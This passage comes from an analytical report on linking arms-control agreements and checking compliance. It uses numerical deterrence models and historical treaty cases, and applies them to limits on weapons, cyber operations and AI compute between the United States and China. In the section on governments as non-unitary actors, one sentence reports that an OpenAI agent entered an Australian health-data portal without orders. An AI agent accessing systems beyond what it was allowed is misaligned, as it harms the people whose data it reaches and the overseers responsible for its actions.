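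The losses can interact as well. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* distinguishes issues that are substitutes from issues that are complements. With substitutes, cooperation on one can partly make up for its absence on the other, so losing both at once hurts more than the two separate losses combined. Linkage then adds to the power to deter cheating. With complements, each agreement is worth more while the other is in force. Ending one already destroys much of the value of both, and the threat to end the second adds less. The same work suggests that governments may then do better by giving the issues to separate, independent agencies. (Conconi describes a model of trade and environmental policy, by Limão, in which linkage can help with complements too, so the answer depends partly on how the issues interact.)

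If armies respond to a limit on weapons by moving effort into cyber operations, limits in the two areas are probably complements, because each is worth more when the other prevents that shift. This is a good reason to want limits in both areas, but a weaker reason to make each limit lapse when somebody breaks the other.

### False alarms

So far, the example has assumed that the other side always discovers cheating and never accuses an honest government. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, stressed that reciprocity depends on being able to tell cooperation from cheating. This will often be difficult in the areas this report covers, especially cyber operations, where the victim may be unable to prove who was responsible.

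Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that one side mistakenly accuses the other and the package ends. An agreement that both sides keep then has a 0.95 chance of surviving each year. A unit of benefit next year is worth 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76, and the factor falls from 4 to 0.76/0.24, or about 3.17. Keeping the weapons and compute package is now worth 15.8, less than the 16 gained by cheating, so the package fails. With the same rate of false alarms, the weapons limit alone would still hold easily, because keeping it is worth 9.5 and cheating gains only 4.

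Once mistakes are possible, the pair of limits in this example narrowly fails to hold, and slightly different numbers would have made it hold. But joining the limits greatly reduces the tolerance for false alarms. The weapons limit alone could survive a false-alarm rate of up to about 28% a year, while the pair breaks down at just under 5%. By joining the two, the governments have used the weapons limit's margin of safety to support the compute limit, which leaves little room for mistakes.

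Joining areas also exposes each to the other's false alarms. If mistaken accusations arise independently in weapons and compute, each with a 5% chance per year, then the chance that at least one of them ends the package is 9.75%. The factor falls to about 2.6, and the pair is worth only 13 against 16. Thomas gives a starker example of two markets, each with a one-in-four chance of a slump that a firm cannot distinguish from secret price-cutting by its rival. If the firms treat the markets separately, the probability is 9/16 that both cartels survive, 6/16 that only one does, and 1/16 that both collapse. If a collapse in one brings down the other, the probability that both survive is still 9/16, but the probability that both collapse rises to 7/16, because the firms can no longer cooperate in one market while competing in the other.

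Thomas also finds that firms may do better to keep markets separate even when linking them would deter cheating. In his model, firms have perfect information in one market, but the second has slumps that look like cheating. If the slumps come more than half the time, the firms lose more from repeated price wars in the first market than they gain from higher prices in the second. The same logic could apply to a government that risks a workable weapons limit to support a cyber limit that produces frequent disputes.

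### Softer penalties

The governments could make the package less likely to collapse by suspending cooperation for a time instead of ending it. A short suspension does less damage after a mistaken accusation, but it also deters less. In the example above, with a 5% chance of false alarms, a three-year suspension would be long enough to deter cheating on the weapons limit alone. The weapons and compute pair would need an eight-year suspension even if nobody ever made a mistaken accusation. With the 5% risk, even ending cooperation permanently would not quite deter cheating on the pair. Thomas similarly argues that cartel members should punish no more than they must to prevent cheating, because price wars will break out even when everybody is honest.

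Another possibility is to respond more mildly to one bad result and more harshly to two at once. Firms in Thomas's model can sometimes gain by treating collapses in sales this way. In one example, the rule raises the value of the firms' expected future profits by 136% after a slump in the more predictable market alone, and cuts it by 96% after slumps in both markets. The rule has a weakness if signals are too reliable, because a cheater can break the agreement in one market, count on the other to look normal, and blame the bad result on luck. A government that broke only the compute limit could do the same.

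Better fact-finding may help more than a change in penalties. If an inquiry cleared up half the mistaken accusations before they ended the package, the false-alarm rate would fall from 5% to 2.5% and the pair would hold again, at 17.7 against 16. This assumes the inquiry doesn't excuse any real cheating or let a cheater gain for another year.

Governments can also include only part of an area in the package. Suppose they banned cyberattacks only on a short list of targets, and this halved both the value of the cyber limit and the gain from breaking it. The package of three would then have a value of 22 against a gain of 21 from breaking it, so it would hold, at least if there were no false alarms. The ban would have to leave out operations that brought a large share of the gain.

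### What an offer to link reveals

According to Trager's *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (2010), the political scientist James Morrow argued in 1992 that an attempt to link issues can look like weakness as well as willingness to compromise. If Washington offered to ease its chip controls in return for a weapons limit, Beijing might conclude that Washington expected the controls to fail, and hold out for more. A government that fears this reaction may never make the offer.

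Trager argues that talks on several issues can also show resolve. In his model, one state makes demands on two issues, the other decides what to concede, and the first then chooses whether to fight or, in another interpretation, to reject the agreement. Neither state knows how much the other cares about each issue. In his example, the second state initially believes there is a 60% chance that the first would fight over issue one. If the first state says it would fight over that issue but not the other, the second can be certain that this is true. If the first says it would fight over both, the second raises its estimate of the chance that this is true from 36% to 69%.

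Such statements can be believable even though making them carries no direct penalty, because exaggerating puts the issue a state cares about more at risk. Suppose the first state cares only about issue one, values a complete victory at 50 and war at 20, and would lose just 5 by conceding issue two. It does better by telling the truth, which gets it issue one for certain, an outcome worth 45. If it claims to care about both issues, it has a 64% chance of getting everything and a 36% chance of war, worth 39.2 on average.

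Morrow's pessimistic outcome is still possible in this model. If each side believes that only a weak side offers to compromise, neither will make an offer, and neither will ever see evidence that the belief is wrong. Trager's result therefore gives negotiators a reason to try an offer, but they cannot use it to predict how Beijing or Washington would interpret one.

### Governments are not single actors

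All these calculations treat a government as one person who weighs every gain against every loss. In practice, one organisation may gain from cheating while another bears the loss. A cyber unit might value an intrusion at 10 and care only about losing the cyber agreement, worth 4, even though the government would also lose the weapons agreement. Linkage deters that unit only if someone who cares about both agreements controls the unit and knows what it is doing. Accidents by private companies raise a similar problem. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian health-data portal in June 2026 without orders from any government, and a linked package would need a rule on whether such an event counts as a breach.

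Domestic officials who dislike the weapons limit might also publicise an ambiguous intrusion to bring down the whole package. *Linkage Politics*, by Lohmann (1997), models how a domestic bargain and an international agreement can be linked so that a breach of either ends cooperation on the other. This extra punishment can strengthen both agreements, but Lohmann also identifies conditions in which governments do better by de-linking them.

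The theory of issue linkage is much better developed than the evidence on how often it works. Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, found no direct, systematic evidence that linkage helps states reach agreements or stay committed to them, only some suggestive case studies and a few indirect statistical tests. One difficulty was identifying linkage, since governments may trade concessions in private and publish the resulting agreements separately.

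## How has linkage worked in past arms control?

Statistical evidence on issue linkage is thin, so most of what scholars know about linkage in arms control comes from the histories of a few treaties. Governments have linked weapons or bases that affected each other's military value, such as missiles and the defences against them, and this has sometimes made a treaty possible. They have also linked arms agreements to a rival's conduct in another dispute, such as an invasion or an arms sale, but this has mostly stopped talks or ratification while the conduct continued.

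### Battleships and bases, 1922

In November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington to end a battleship race between the United States, Britain and Japan. Japanese planners wanted a battle fleet at least 70% as strong as the American one, while the Americans insisted on no more than 60%, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, who led the Japanese delegation, accepted 60% in return for a pledge that Britain and the United States would not turn their Pacific islands into bases from which to challenge Japan, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* recounts. A U.S. State Department record from 1936 traces this pledge to a private talk between Kato and the British delegate Arthur Balfour on 1 December 1921.

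*Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, contains both halves of the trade. Article IV capped the battle fleets at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 tons for Japan. In Article XIX, the three powers agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases, or enlarge repair yards, in listed Pacific territories, including the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Formosa. The article exempted Hawaii and did not cover Singapore, which lies west of the meridian that bounded the British part.

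The limits on ships and bases were linked because a fleet loses strength as it sails away from its dockyards. Suppose, for illustration, that the American fleet would lose 30% of its effective strength fighting near Japan from Hawaii, but only 10% with a fully equipped base at Manila. Its 525,000 tons would then count for 367,500 without the base and 472,500 with it, against Japan's 315,000. Kato could therefore accept the lower ratio more safely if the Americans left Manila as it was.

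The United States gave up little for this. Many American naval officers feared for the Philippines and Guam, but Congress was unlikely to fund large bases there or to finish the battleships the navy had planned in 1916.

The naval limits also depended on a political settlement in East Asia, although no clause linked the two. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922) says the United States aimed to improve conditions in the Far East so that war would be less likely and the powers could then limit their armaments. Separate treaties replaced Britain's alliance with Japan and committed the powers to respect China's territory. After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, Secretary of State Henry Stimson published a letter arguing that all these treaties depended on one another. He wrote that the United States had given up its lead in battleships and left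 Guam and the Philippines unfortified partly because it relied on the promise about China. Even so, the United States stayed in the naval treaty.

The treaty's limits on battleships had meanwhile displaced competition to cruisers, which are smaller and faster. The treaty held each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build, and navies soon began building cruisers to those limits. A conference in Geneva failed to agree on cruisers in 1927, and the powers did not set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines until they met in London in 1930, eight years after the treaty.

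The London treaty split the Japanese navy. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, used Japanese naval records to trace how officers on the Naval General Staff increasingly opposed the Navy Ministry's policy of limitation, leading to a violent clash over the London terms. The opponents of limitation won, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Under Article XXIII, one power's notice ended the treaty for everybody, in this case at the end of 1936.

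Japan thus lost the limit on American bases along with the ratio it resented. It apparently still wanted the limit, since U.S. State Department records show American officials discussing whether Tokyo had made new inquiries about renewing Article XIX, but the article was not renewed. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders believed they would win a naval race and did not raise the alarm. The Institute cites the historian Stephen Pelz's later judgement that this race culminated at Pearl Harbor.

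Linking the ratio to limits on bases probably made the agreement possible, since Kato asked for the link, and the limits on battleships lasted 14 years. But the link did not keep Japan in the treaty once officers who rejected the ratio altogether gained control of naval policy. They were willing to risk new American bases in order to free Japan's navy from the treaty's limits.

### Missile defence and nuclear missiles, 1972 to 2002

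Half a century later, the United States and the Soviet Union made a similar trade between nuclear missiles and the anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) meant to shoot them down. If one side deploys 100 ABMs that each stop one warhead, the other needs 100 more warheads to do the same damage as before. A limit on missiles is therefore hard to keep while defences are growing, and a limit on defences is worth less to a government that faces ever more missiles.

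By 1970 Moscow wanted an agreement on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) alone. Washington refused, because the number of Soviet missiles was rising quickly while the American number had levelled off. In May 1971 the two governments announced that they would settle ABM limits together with "certain measures" on offensive weapons. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed agreements on both in Moscow on 26 May 1972, at the end of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I).

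Article VIII of the Interim Agreement let it enter into force only when the two governments exchanged their ratifications of the ABM Treaty. The ABM Treaty had no end date and allowed each side two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they cut this to one site each. The Interim Agreement froze missile launchers for five years, at roughly 1,700 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union.

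The American delegation added a further link on 9 May 1972, when it threatened in a unilateral statement to leave the ABM Treaty if limits on offensive weapons did not improve. Its leader, Gerard Smith, said that if the two sides did not reach a more complete agreement on offensive weapons within five years, American "supreme interests" could be in jeopardy, and this "would constitute a basis for withdrawal from the ABM Treaty". The phrase "supreme interests" matched the treaty's withdrawal clause.

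The five years ended in October 1977 without a new treaty, but the United States did not withdraw from the ABM Treaty. It had little reason to, because it had closed its only ABM site, in North Dakota, in 1976 and did not want to build the defences the treaty prevented. Its threat to leave could therefore put little pressure on the Soviet Union.

The larger gap in SALT I was that it limited launchers but not warheads. Both countries were developing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. A side that replaced 100 single-warhead missiles with 100 three-warhead missiles gained 200 warheads without adding a launcher. During the 1970s, the number of strategic warheads roughly doubled on the American side and roughly tripled on the Soviet side, while launcher numbers changed far less.

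The treaty alone does not explain this. The United States had first tested MIRVs in 1968 and deployed them in 1970, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, which the ABM Treaty later kept small. SALT I did not restrict the MIRV programme, which continued even though the ABM Treaty had removed one of its main justifications. Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's chief negotiator, told reporters in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder beforehand about a world with MIRVs.

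The two countries tried to reverse this development in START II, signed in January 1993, which banned multiple warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles and cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 strategic warheads. When the Russian parliament approved it in 2000, it tied the treaty to missile defence. Russia would complete ratification only after the United States approved a set of 1997 agreements that included terms on missile defence, and Russia would have the right to leave START II if the United States left the ABM Treaty. The US Senate never approved the 1997 agreements, so START II did not enter into force.

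President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. The link between the two treaties appears to have been triggered as its drafters intended, but it did not deter the US withdrawal, because the Bush administration wanted missile defences and did not much value START II.

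Russia enforced the ABM Treaty's link to START II but not its link to START I. In June 1991, before START I was signed, the Soviet government said that an American exit from the ABM Treaty would also be grounds for leaving START I. Yet when the United States left in 2002, Russia stayed in START I, which was in force and provided for inspections, until it expired in 2009. In May 2002, Bush and President Vladimir Putin had also signed a new treaty with a ceiling of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads, lower than START II's. Russia thus gave up START II's ban on multiple warheads but continued to reduce its total number of warheads.

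The longer-term damage from the American exit is harder to judge. In March 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons, including a hypersonic glide vehicle and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's reply to the exit. Russian weapons designers may have wanted some of these anyway. The link between offence and defence still matters to Russia and China. When their officials discussed missile defence in November 2025, both countries were worried about Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, according to VTC News' *Nga* (2025).

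### Reykjavik and the INF Treaty

A link between missiles and defences prevented an agreement in October 1986, when President Ronald Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik. Gorbachev offered a package that would halve strategic weapons and remove both sides' intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return, Reagan would promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years and would confine work on space-based defences to the laboratory during that time.

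The condition was aimed at the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's research programme for a missile shield. Over two days the leaders came close to agreement on both kinds of missile, and even discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. But Reagan would not accept the laboratory limit, and Gorbachev would not agree to any part of the package without it, so they signed nothing.

On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union was ready to take the intermediate-range missiles out of the package and sign a separate agreement on them at once. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them.

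The treaty came soon after Gorbachev dropped the link, although the American position on SDI had not changed. This is good evidence that the link had been blocking agreement. Gorbachev had also offered in October 1985 to settle the intermediate-range missiles separately, before he tied them back to SDI at Reykjavik. But the link was not the only obstacle. During 1987 the negotiators still had to settle shorter-range missiles, missiles based in Soviet Asia, and inspections. Soviet opinion on SDI was also changing. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, argued at a Moscow forum in February 1987 that the shield would not work and that Moscow should stop tying missile agreements to SDI. If he was right, Moscow was giving up good agreements to stop a system that might never threaten it.

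The intermediate-range missiles were also the easiest part to separate. A shield over the United States would have made Soviet intercontinental missiles less useful, but would have had little effect on the balance between missiles stationed in and around Europe. Moscow did not drop the link between SDI and strategic weapons as a condition for a treaty until September 1989. It signed START I in July 1991, relying instead on the statement about the ABM Treaty. The two sides could therefore agree to limit one weapon without new limits on another that strongly interacted with it, at least while the ABM Treaty still restrained missile defence.

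Soviet negotiators dropped the link between the INF Treaty and limits on SDI. The Soviet Union then destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, more than twice as many as the United States, while SDI continued. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, a former US official who worked on both Russian arms control and Chinese AI policy, writes that leading Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. He adds that these strategists believe Soviet concessions weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. A Chinese negotiator who shares that view might see dropping a link as a mistake to avoid.

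### Links to conduct outside the treaty

The United States tied the SALT II arms treaty to the Soviet war in Afghanistan. President Jimmy Carter and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in June 1979. It set equal ceilings on missiles and bombers, with a lower ceiling on missiles that carried multiple warheads. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and Carter responded by asking the Senate on 3 January 1980 to delay its debate on the treaty. The Senate never voted on it, and Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989.

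The SALT II treaty may already have been failing in the Senate when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Senators had spent the autumn arguing about a Soviet brigade in Cuba, and the Armed Services Committee had issued a critical report on the treaty only days before the invasion. When Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, he could have been punishing Moscow, avoiding a defeat, or both.

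The SALT II limits mostly held, although the treaty was never ratified. Each government said it would observe the terms as long as the other did. Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, largely kept to it until 1986, when the United States deliberately exceeded one of the ceilings on bombers and missiles. By then, the treaty would have expired even if it had been ratified.

New START, the last US–Russian nuclear treaty, followed a similar course. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Washington broke off a separate dialogue with Moscow on strategic stability, as Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes. A year later, Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. He complained that the West wanted to inflict a strategic defeat on Russia in Ukraine while asking to inspect Russian nuclear bases.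 Russia stopped inspections and data exchanges but did not withdraw from the treaty, and said it would stay within the numerical limits.

Russia also had a reason for suspending New START that was closer to nuclear forces. Ukrainian drones had struck one of its strategic bomber bases in December 2022, and Russian officials accused Western countries of helping. Even so, Putin was linking the treaty to the war in Ukraine, on which it had no clause. It also had no clause that allowed suspension, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid. The treaty's preamble does recognise the relationship between offensive and defensive weapons, and Russia stated when it signed in 2010 that an American build-up of missile defences could lead it to withdraw, but it never invoked that statement.

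China has used the same kind of link. Chinese and American officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but in July 2024 China's foreign ministry announced that it was suspending the talks because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. The sales continued. The talks had not produced any limits, but the United States lost its main official channel for asking why China's arsenal was growing.

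Beijing applied the link between nuclear talks and Taiwan selectively. In November 2024, four months after China halted the talks, Xi and Biden affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, although the dispute over Taiwan was no closer to a settlement. The Arms Control Association reports that Chinese and American officials also met quietly at multilateral gatherings during 2026 to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing.

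### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear powers without agreed limits for the first time in decades. The countries could not extend the treaty again, but they could have kept observing its ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads. Putin offered in September 2025 to do so for another year. Trump said at the time that this sounded like a good idea, but his government gave no formal answer (Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *Fears of nuclear arms race rise as US-Russia treaty expires*).

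In the treaty's last days, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control was impossible without China because of its "vast and rapidly growing stockpile". This made a limit on Russia depend on the consent of a country that had consistently refused such talks. Rubio had a military reason, since the United States has to plan for both rivals at once and a ceiling agreed with Moscow also restricts what the United States can deploy against Beijing. But the immediate effect was that the limit on Russia lapsed with no limit on China to replace it.

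The American Conservative's *Salvaging a New START* (2026) suggested another explanation shortly before the treaty expired, guessing that Trump's advisers did not want to be seen returning to normal business with Moscow during the war in Ukraine. It described this as understandable but a huge mistake, arguing that stability with the largest nuclear power matters too much to depend on the war. The two governments' positions had earlier been reversed. Washington offered nuclear talks without preconditions in 2023, and in January 2024 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, refused to separate them from the West's support for Ukraine.

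The United States and Russia reportedly had an informal understanding not to do anything drastic for six months, according to *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026). Lewis and Stein saw little agreement about what a future deal would contain. When the six months ended in August, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making new proposals.

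China objects to joining nuclear disarmament talks because its arsenal is much smaller than that of the United States. Zaobao's *中国回应无核化* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said it would be "unfair, unreasonable and impossible" to ask China to take part at this stage. She argued that China's nuclear forces are on a different scale and that the United States, with its huge arsenal, has a special duty to disarm first. Reuters' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* (2026) cites estimates of about 410 Chinese warheads in 2023 against some 3,700 American ones. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, so the gap is narrowing but will remain large for years.

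A month after Mao's statement, Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Their text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear weapons. Its other points concern reform of the United Nations, petroleum production, and the International Criminal Court. No point is conditional on any other, so they are not linked. The declaration does not mention AI, conventional forces, Ukraine or Taiwan.

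The meeting weakened two earlier links without formally removing either. China agreed to talk about nuclear risks although the dispute over arms sales to Taiwan continued. The Arms Control Association observes that Xi's published statement also omitted China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. China may still hold to that condition in private. Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asked the Chinese to stop building, they asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons. After the meeting he told Reuters that agreeing to limits would be "a very hard thing for me as a president to do". All three leaders may have been able to accept a dialogue on risks because it does not require either concession.

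### How far the cases support a rule

The table sorts the main cases by whether the linked matters affect each other's military value.

| What governments linked | Military interaction | Where they stated the link | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship ratio and Pacific bases, 1922 | Strong | Same treaty | Agreement; both limits ended in 1936 |
| Missile defences and launchers, 1972 | Strong | Entry-into-force clause; US statement | Agreement; Washington did not carry out its threat |
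| START I and the ABM Treaty, 1991 | Strong | Soviet statement | Russia stayed in START I when the ABM Treaty ended |
| START II and the ABM Treaty, 2000 | Strong | Russian ratification law | Russia abandoned START II in 2002 |
| Intermediate-range missiles and SDI, 1986 | Weak | Soviet negotiating position | No agreement until Moscow dropped the link |
| SALT II and Afghanistan, 1980 | None | Carter's request to the Senate | No ratification; limits mostly held until 1986 |
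| New START and Ukraine, 2023 | Slight | Putin's announcement | Inspections and data exchange stopped; Russia said it would keep the limits |
| Nuclear talks and arms sales to Taiwan, 2024 | None | Chinese foreign ministry | Talks stopped |

The agreements of 1922 and 1972 suggest that linking weapons helps when each limit makes the other safer to accept and both sides are willing to bargain over both. Reagan would not bargain over SDI, and at Reykjavik the link blocked a missile agreement that both leaders wanted. Links between weapons had much less effect after signature. Japan and the Bush administration broke linked agreements when they no longer valued the other half, while Russia overlooked a breach because it still valued the remaining agreement, START I. This fits the theory of enforcement linkage, in which the threat to end an agreement deters only a government that wants to keep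 it.

Links to political conduct have a poorer record if they were meant to change that conduct, since none of the three in the table did. They may have served other purposes, such as showing disapproval or satisfying opinion at home. Governments also tended to suspend the parts of an arrangement they could easily do without, such as meetings and inspections, and to keep numerical limits for longer. One likely reason is that exceeding a missile ceiling takes money and time, and invites the other side to do the same. The US–China commitments on AI consist largely of meetings and a communication line, which are the parts governments have found easiest to stop.

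Political disputes do not always stop arms control, however. In May 1972 Nixon mined the harbour of Haiphong, in North Vietnam, where Soviet ships were unloading, and Brezhnev still received him in Moscow two weeks later to sign SALT I. Reagan signed the INF Treaty while Soviet troops were still fighting the war in Afghanistan that had stopped SALT II. Such cases are easy to overlook because governments rarely announce a decision not to impose a link. A list of declared links therefore makes political disputes look more damaging to arms control than they are.

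Eight cases are too few to separate the effect of linkage from other causes. Six are between Washington and Moscow, and these are not independent, since the START I, START II and SDI cases all depended on the ABM Treaty. Gorbachev's need to cut military spending could explain the INF Treaty about as well as his decision to drop the link does. McGuire emphasizes fear, noting that US–Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban missile crisis. If he is right, shared fear may have mattered more than how the negotiators grouped the issues.

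The strongest evidence comes from two cases in which a participant either stated the bargain openly or changed only the link. In 1921, Kato said what he wanted in return for accepting the lower ratio. In 1987, Gorbachev stopped making a deal on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to SDI, although the dispute over SDI remained unresolved. These cases suggest that a link can make or block a particular deal. They don't show how often it will do so, especially for software and computing power, which are much harder to count than battleships or missiles.

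## How has compliance been checked in past arms control?

The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to check compliance with their first nuclear limits, and agreed to let inspectors into each other's missile bases fifteen years later. Inspectors then counted the weapons each side had declared, while intelligence services searched for any it had hidden. These methods worked well for large objects with an obvious military purpose. Governments have never agreed on routine inspections for biological weapons, which a laboratory can make with much the same equipment as vaccines.

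### Satellites under SALT

The SALT I agreements of 1972 provided for no inspections, because the Soviet Union feared espionage, as Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Each side relied on "national technical means", the treaties' term for satellites, radars and other equipment that a state uses to watch another from outside. This method suited missile silos, which took months to build and could not move, so a satellite would pass over a silo many times before it held a missile.

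The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. They also set up a joint commission to discuss puzzling findings. In 1973, for example, American analysts noticed silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile bases and suspected extra launchers. Soviet officials answered that the silos housed launch-control posts, and the United States eventually accepted this. The Soviet Union complained that the US Air Force was hiding silos under large shelters during construction, and the Americans later made the shelters smaller.

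Satellites could photograph a missile silo but could not show how many warheads the missile inside carried. SALT II dealt with this through a counting rule. Once a side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several. The other side could observe those tests by radar and by intercepting telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight.

Satellites also detected one serious violation. In 1983 they photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow an early-warning radar. The Reagan administration publicly accused Moscow within months but stayed in the treaty, and the Soviet government admitted the breach only in 1989. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to call out violations or act on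 them seriously because it wants to protect the arms control process. Krasnoyarsk supports only half of this complaint, since Washington did call out the violation. Better satellites would not have shortened the six years between the discovery and the Soviet admission.

### Inspectors and factory gates under the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned missiles that were smaller than silo-based ones and carried on mobile launchers, which could move at night to avoid detection by satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed to carry out inspections in stages.

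Under the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union first gave each other lists of their missiles and launchers, with locations and dimensions. Inspectors visited the listed sites in July and August 1988 to check the lists. They then watched as crews burned, blew up, crushed or launched the 2,692 missiles. Each side could also make short-notice visits to declared sites, including closed bases. The treaty allowed each side 20 of these visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, a total of 185, not counting the first inspections and the visits to watch destruction.

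Compliance was harder to check at Votkinsk, where a Soviet factory assembled the SS-25. The treaty allowed this long-range missile, but its first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. Up to 30 American monitors lived near the plant and watched its perimeter and gates around the clock, without going inside. When a vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile came out, they could measure its load and, in some cases, X-ray part of the missile in its canister. Soviet monitors did the same kind of work outside a plant in Magna, Utah. In March 1990, the Soviet side moved missiles out of Votkinsk without a scan because the two governments were still arguing about how to operate the X-ray machine.

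The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban continued. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and American officials later said the flight tests had begun in the late 2000s. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Baker tentatively judges American monitoring adequate because it found the missile. But the public accusation came several years after the first tests, and inspectors limited to declared sites might not have found the missile any sooner.

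### Serial numbers and warhead counts under New START

New START, in force from 2011, relied less on permanent monitors and more on record-keeping. Every missile and heavy bomber carried a unique identifier. When a weapon moved to another base or left service, its owner notified the other side. Each side could therefore track the other's individual weapons in a database and check its records against the identifiers on the missiles.

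Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. The inspectors named the base only after they landed in the country. At a missile base, their hosts told them how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. A crew opened the front of the missile and laid a soft cover over the warheads so the inspectors could count the bulges without seeing the design.

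Suppose Russia had put extra warheads on one missile in ten. Ten inspections in a year, each of one randomly chosen missile, would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one of these missiles, and two years of inspections would have had an 88% chance. Because the hosts could not know which missile the inspectors would pick, a few visits had a good chance of detecting large-scale cheating.

By February 2023, the State Department had counted 328 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications under New START. All the inspections took place before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020, so the two sides had used nearly their full inspection quotas. After Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States went back to monitoring Russian forces from outside the country. The State Department later judged that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during part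 of 2024, but could not be sure.

Even at its best, New START's verification system checked only the weapons that the treaty covered. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, notes that some experts opposed extending the treaty unconditionally for five years in 2021. They wanted a shorter extension tied to talks on weapons the treaty did not limit, namely shorter-range nuclear weapons and the new types Putin had announced.

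### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It has no inspectors and no system for verifying compliance. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its germ-weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made medicines. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Satellite images of the plant could not show what was growing in its fermenters, and for years Western governments could not prove that the Soviet explanation was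 false.

In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and gave an insider's account of the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, about 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention entered into force. By comparison, American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar, which violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, before it could operate.

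Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials argued that the proposed inspections would not catch cheats, who could clean their equipment before a visit, and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

### What inspections reveal

Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) argues that the second of these fears is the main obstacle to arms control in general. A state accepts a limit only if it can detect the other side's cheating. But inspectors who can detect cheating may also learn where a base is weak or how a weapon works, which their government could use in a war or an arms race. The two sides cannot reach a deal if confidence in compliance requires more access than the inspected state can safely give.

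Their model puts this into numbers. Let p be the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and t the chance that the other side detects it if it does not. Let S be the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance, G the cheater's gain from success compared with being caught and punished, and k the cost of the effort. As before, d discounts future benefits. The state will not cheat secretly if

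d × [p + t(1 − p)] × S ≥ d × p × G − k.

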